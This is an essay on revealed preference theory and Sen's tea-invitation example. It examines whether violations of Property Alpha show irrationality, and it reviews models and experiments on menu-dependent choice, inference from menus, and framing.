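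Even then, the number of rankings is a poor guide to how sensible a person is. The cake-eater needs log₂ N rankings for N slices, rounded up, which makes three for eight slices and ten for a thousand. A voter who always picks the middle of N candidates on a left-right scale also follows a simple rule, but needs nearly N − 1 rankings when N is large. Kalai and colleagues admit that their approach is crude in this respect, and that two rankings seem a good explanation of the restaurant case partly because it is easy to say when each one applies.

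In *Choice via Dual Ownership*, Bhardwaj and LiCalzi (2026) model when each ranking applies, using two preferences and a rule that assigns every menu to one of them, called the menu's owner. The owners could be two people, such as a parent and a child, or two ways of thinking in one person. No single preference can own two menus if the choices from them together violate Alpha, so the guest's two menus must have different owners.

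They then let ownership change only once as a menu grows. For people who choose one option from each menu, this is equivalent to a weakened form of Alpha that permits at most one violation along any chain of menus in which each contains the one before. The guest satisfies it, but so does anyone else with three options, because only a pair and the full set can conflict, so no chain is long enough for a second violation.

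With four options, the weakened rule begins to exclude some sensible people. Baccelli's kosher diner breaks it by reversing himself twice along one chain, from fish to steak and back to fish as the menu grows, although he learns something relevant each time. Limiting the number of reversals suits a parent who takes over the larger decisions from a child, but it has no obvious justification for someone learning from the menu, since a second piece of information can cancel the first.

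### Do the repairs answer Sen?

Bossert and Suzumura describe the outcome as a "peaceful co-existence" between their theory and Sen's criticism. They accept that we can't tell whether someone is rational from the pattern of their choices alone. But they think revealed preference theory can survive the criticism if economists modify its axioms to allow for norms.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues think that the repairs, including their own, do not answer Sen's objection. A theorist has to know that the guest cares about his company before she can split tea into two options, t₁ and t₂. For the twin, who makes the same choices, she should treat tea as one option and conclude that he is incoherent.

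Goal rationality concerns whether a person's aims are sensible, while structural rationality concerns whether the person's choices fit together given those aims. Economists usually avoid judging aims, and consistency rules seem to let them assess structure alone. But to apply a consistency rule, a theorist must first list the options, which requires assumptions about what the person cares about. A theorist who lists the options as "apple" and "pear" has assumed that the diner cares only about which fruit she eats. The same problem arises if we begin with preferences instead of choices, because we can't check whether preferences are transitive until we have decided what they are preferences between.

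Bhattacharyya and colleagues have the stronger case in this dispute, and Bossert and Suzumura's own theorems support them. Each theorem starts from a norm that the theorist has to supply. If we inferred the norm from the choices instead, we could excuse any choices, as we have seen.

Kalai and colleagues work from choices alone. They agree with Sen that a model that leaves out a person's motives needs correcting, however few rankings it takes to fit the choices. They offer their method mainly for cases where the theorist knows only the choices. The tea invitation is one of the worst cases for the method because, with only three options, two rankings are enough to fit the choices of the guest, his twin and the man who would rather have had the cocaine.

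## What observed choices can show about rationality

Suppose an observer knows only the guest's two choices and can't ask him about them. The choices violate Property Alpha, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues argue that she can't tell from this alone whether he is incoherent.

By writing "tea" on both menus, she assumes that tea is the same thing to him each time, so his choices conflict with two hypotheses taken together:

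1. Her description of the options captures everything he cares about.
2. Under a description that does capture it, his choices satisfy Alpha.

At least one of these assumptions is false, but the choices alone don't show which. This is a joint-hypothesis problem, which arises whenever a prediction rests on more than one assumption. Bhattacharyya and colleagues give the everyday example of a diner who prefers cold salad to hot soup on a warm day and soup to salad on a cold one. An observer who records the dishes but not the weather will see a reversal.

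A fuller description helps, but people can have any number of aims, so the observer may always have missed one. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore reject both the view that a violation proves incoherence and the view that some hidden concern must explain it. The observer can say that the man is incoherent only if she knows everything that matters to him.

They are right, but their argument shows only that the observer can't be certain which hypothesis is true. The observer could still find good evidence for one hypothesis over the other, for example by learning that the man avoids drug users elsewhere. That evidence would come from outside the two choices, as Sen said it must.

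Ties between options are a further difficulty, because the observer sees only the option a person took and not the others he would have accepted. If he didn't mind whether he had tea or went home, he could do one on Tuesday and the other on Friday without violating Alpha. The observer would have to see him face each menu several times to find out whether he was indifferent.

Records of many people can also mislead when the menu each person sees depends on their preferences. Suppose half the people in a town always prefer tea to going home, the other half always prefer going home, and hosts offer cocaine only to the second half. Everyone with the short menu has tea and everyone with the long one leaves. The totals match the choices of Sen's guest, although nobody has changed their mind or learned anything. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) deals with such data,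 which online platforms produce when they use predictions of customers' choices to decide what to show them. The analyst then needs to know how often each menu occurs, as well as what people choose from it. Some supermarket scanner data include both the products on the shelf and the purchase.

### What is left of revealed preference

The example shows that observed choice does not work as a definition of preference. If preferring tea to going home just means choosing tea when both are available, the guest prefers each to the other. An economist could attribute a separate preference to him for each menu, but that preference would only restate the choice it was supposed to explain.

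As a test of rationality, the method can err in both directions. The guest fails the test although his choices make sense. If he disliked bad company just as much but stayed for tea whatever the host offered, he would pass, though he would do worse by his own standards.

Prediction is a more promising use of observed choices, since a forecaster needn't care whether people are rational. Past choices are a good guide when the same menu comes up again. For a new menu, the observer needs some idea of why the guest left. If the next host offers gin with the tea, an observer who thinks long menus put the guest off will expect him to leave. If she thinks he was judging the host, her forecast depends on what an offer of gin suggests about a person.

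A defender of revealed preference can reply that economists developed the theory for shoppers with a budget, who learn little about the options from the menu itself. When bread gets cheaper, a shopper can afford new combinations of goods but learns almost nothing about how bread tastes. Unless she judges quality by price, bread is the same option before and after the price change, so choices that violate the theory's consistency conditions are harder to defend as rational.

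This is a good reason to trust the description of the options in such cases, but it doesn't guarantee that shoppers are consistent. *Categorize Then Choose* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2008) reviews mixed evidence on consistency. Several experiments on budget choices found substantial violations of the generalized axiom of revealed preference, which extends the weak axiom to chains of choices. Others found people largely consistent, and Andreoni and Harbaugh argue that most of the violations are small, meaning that slightly smaller budgets would remove the conflict.

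### Different menus and different wording

Sen distinguishes menu dependence from framing, in which people face the same decision in different words. Patients who prefer a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate" are responding to framing, because the two descriptions are logically equivalent. The guest's two menus give him different options, so we can defend his switch without defending every effect of wording.

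The distinction is sound, but it doesn't separate sensible responses from foolish ones. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, point out that speakers don't pick their words at random. People are more likely to call a four-ounce container holding two ounces "half empty" if it used to be full. Likewise, when a speaker describes a treatment by its survival rate, a listener can infer that it saves more patients than the alternatives. Leong and colleagues (2017) found that framing effects of this kind weaken when the experimenter blocks such inferences.

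Grouping the options on a menu can have a similar effect. *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice* reports that people choose differently when the same options are grouped differently, because they take the grouping as a sign of what others choose most often. The options stay the same, as in framing, but people believe they have learned something, as the tea guest does.

### Learning from a menu that someone chose

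For cases where the context may be informative, McKenzie and colleagues propose testing coherence by whether the change in choices across menus matches the change in beliefs that the menus produce, rather than by whether choices stay the same. The guest passes this test, but his twin, who leaves although he doesn't care about company, fails it.

Zettelmeyer, Prelec and Wernerfelt (1997), in *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, measured how much of two well-known menu effects such learning could explain. In the attraction effect, one of two products becomes more popular when a third is added that is clearly worse than it but not clearly worse than the other. In the compromise effect, a product becomes more popular when adding a more extreme one makes it the middle option.

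Inference can produce the compromise effect. Suppose a woman thinks her taste in cameras is about average but doesn't know the market. Offered cameras at $200 and $400, she chooses the cheaper one. When the shop adds one at $800, she concludes that prices go higher than she thought and that $400 is about the middle, so she chooses the $400 camera. Like the guest, she has violated Alpha because an option she didn't want changed her mind about the others.

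McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment by Zettelmeyer and colleagues in which participants first compared their own tastes with those of other consumers. For each type of product, they then saw either two products or the same two plus a third, and estimated how good each was relative to everything on the market. They made their choices a week later. The researchers used the taste ratings and quality estimates to predict how far the third product should shift the choices of someone who was only drawing inferences. They found that inference accounted for two-thirds of the average size of the effects and about half of the variation between product categories.

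The week's delay makes it less likely that people chose a product just because they had recently rated it highly. But a third of the average effect remains unexplained, and there are other reasons to doubt that inference fully explains the effect. In *Fast then Slow*, Gaudeul and Crosetto (2019) paid participants for good choices and tracked which option they considered best as they went along. The attraction effect disappeared once participants had time and an incentive to revise their choices. They may have used the extra option as a rough clue until they had worked out the values for themselves, or it may simply have distracted them. Castillo notes that researchers have also observed the attraction effect in birds, bees, moulds, monkeys and frogs, which presumably do not reason about why an option is on offer.

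In a 2014 experiment that McKenzie and colleagues review, Sher and McKenzie tested more directly whether beliefs were enough to produce a reversal. Undergraduates proposed salaries for one or both of two programmers:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Grade average | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Programs written in a fictitious language | 10 | 70 |

Candidate A got the higher salary when participants saw only one candidate, and candidate B did when they saw both. Participants had no way to know whether ten programs was a lot, so the candidates they saw were their only evidence. They also estimated the low, average and high values for the whole pool of applicants, and their estimates varied greatly with which candidates they had seen. The experimenters then gave these estimates to new participants, each of whom saw and rated only one candidate, and the same reversal appeared. Inferences about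 the applicant pool were therefore enough to produce the reversal, at least for salaries. The participants weren't choosing between candidates, so this is not a direct test of Alpha.

Müller-Trede, Sher and McKenzie studied choices among three sound systems with invented attributes. Each system beat one rival on two of the three attributes and lost to the other on two. People who know nothing about the units can reasonably choose whichever system wins on more attributes, which leads them to choose A over B, B over C and C over A. A third of the participants showed cycles too strong for random changes of taste to explain. Anyone who cycles like this must violate Alpha whatever they pick from all three, because the system they pick loses to one of the others in a pair. But the participants chose repeatedly and so saw all three systems. The inference explanation therefore works only if they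 forgot what they had learned from earlier pairs, whereas Sen's guest still remembers the offer of cocaine when choosing.

People can also learn from a menu how much to care about an attribute. Bertini and Wathieu report three controlled experiments and one natural experiment in which people would pay more for high-quality products, and less for low-quality ones, when the range was crowded. They suggest that shoppers infer from a crowded range that other buyers care about fine differences in quality.

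A menu is informative because someone with relevant knowledge chose it, but sellers can exploit the inferences buyers draw from it. Kamenica's *Contextual Inference in Markets* (2008) shows in a theoretical model that the compromise effect can arise when buyers reason correctly about why a firm sells what it does. The firm may respond by stocking an expensive product of needlessly high quality to influence what buyers think of its other products.

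### Menus with little or nothing to teach

An experimenter could test whether people are learning from a menu or choosing inconsistently by showing two groups the same menus, telling one that a knowledgeable person chose the options and the other that a lottery did. A guest who knew that cocaine was on the list by chance would think no worse of the host and would stay. Someone who leaves just because the list is longer would leave in both groups. The test wouldn't work for the cake-eater, because the second-largest slice is the same whether a person or a lottery chose the options.

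Conlon (2025), in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, comes close to this test, though he varied information rather than menus. He set what each attribute was worth to participants, so he knew what they should want. He then told some of them the value of an attribute they already knew, and they knew he had picked the message at random. Although the message gave them no new information, they paid much more attention to that attribute. An economist who inferred preferences from their response would be substantially wrong. Some menu effects may work the same way, with the extra option drawing attention to something people already knew.

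Other experiments describe the options completely, which leaves participants little to learn from the menu. Manzini and Mariotti asked participants to choose among plans for paying out €48 over nine months. One plan paid €8, €16 and €24, for example, while another paid the same amounts in reverse order. The experiment used two sets of four plans, and participants chose from every possible menu in each set. Of the participants, 102 received the payments from one of their choices and 56 received only a €5 fee for turning up.

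Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, used seven lotteries with stated prizes and odds. Their 308 participants in St Andrews and Bonn saw each of 15 menus five times, with no feedback between choices. They could postpone a choice at the risk of a small charge, and one of the 75 decisions counted for payment.

| Experiment | Participants | Broke the weak axiom at least once |
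|---|---|---|
| Manzini and Mariotti, paid by choice | 102 | 52.9% |
| Manzini and Mariotti, fixed fee only | 56 | 39.3% |
| Dohmen and Gerasimou, first 15 choices | 308 | 60% |
| Dohmen and Gerasimou, last 15 choices | 308 | 31.5% |

These figures sound worse than they are, because a single slip counts as a violation. Someone choosing at random would satisfy the weak axiom on one of Manzini and Mariotti's two sets only once in 864 attempts, yet 47% of the paid participants satisfied it on both.

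Half of the paid participants switched as the guest did, choosing an option over each rival in pairs but not when all the options were on one menu. Only 16.7% made circular choices between pairs, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The plans stated every amount and date, so new information about the options can't easily explain the switches. Manzini and Mariotti suggest that people simplify a long menu by first discarding a whole category, such as plans with rising payments, and then comparing what is left. This theory fits the choices of 71.6% of the paid participants, but it is permissive, allowing 9,024 of the 20,736 possible patterns of choice on each set of plans.

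Inference doesn't explain the lottery choices any better, since seeing another lottery doesn't change the stated odds of the first. The share of people who violated Alpha fell from 62% in the first 15 choices to 33% in the last 15. The fall alone wouldn't rule out learning from menus, because the guest also stops violating Alpha once he has seen everything the host has to offer. But because the odds were stated, participants were more likely making fewer mistakes or working out how they felt about risk. By the last round, 78.5% were at most one decision away from following a single strict ranking, and simulated random choosers rarely came that close.

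Ties explain some of the remaining variation. When Dohmen and Gerasimou combined all five rounds and treated different choices from the same menu as possible signs of indifference, 80 people each chose in line with a single ranking, 46 of them only because the ranking could include ties. Even with ties allowed, half of all participants violated Alpha.

Someone with a settled menu-dependent rule like the cake-eater's, such as taking the second-riskiest lottery, would violate Alpha as often in the last round as in the first, so such a rule probably doesn't explain the choices of those who stopped. It may still explain the choices of some of the 101 people who were violating Alpha at the end, but an observer would have to ask them to find out.
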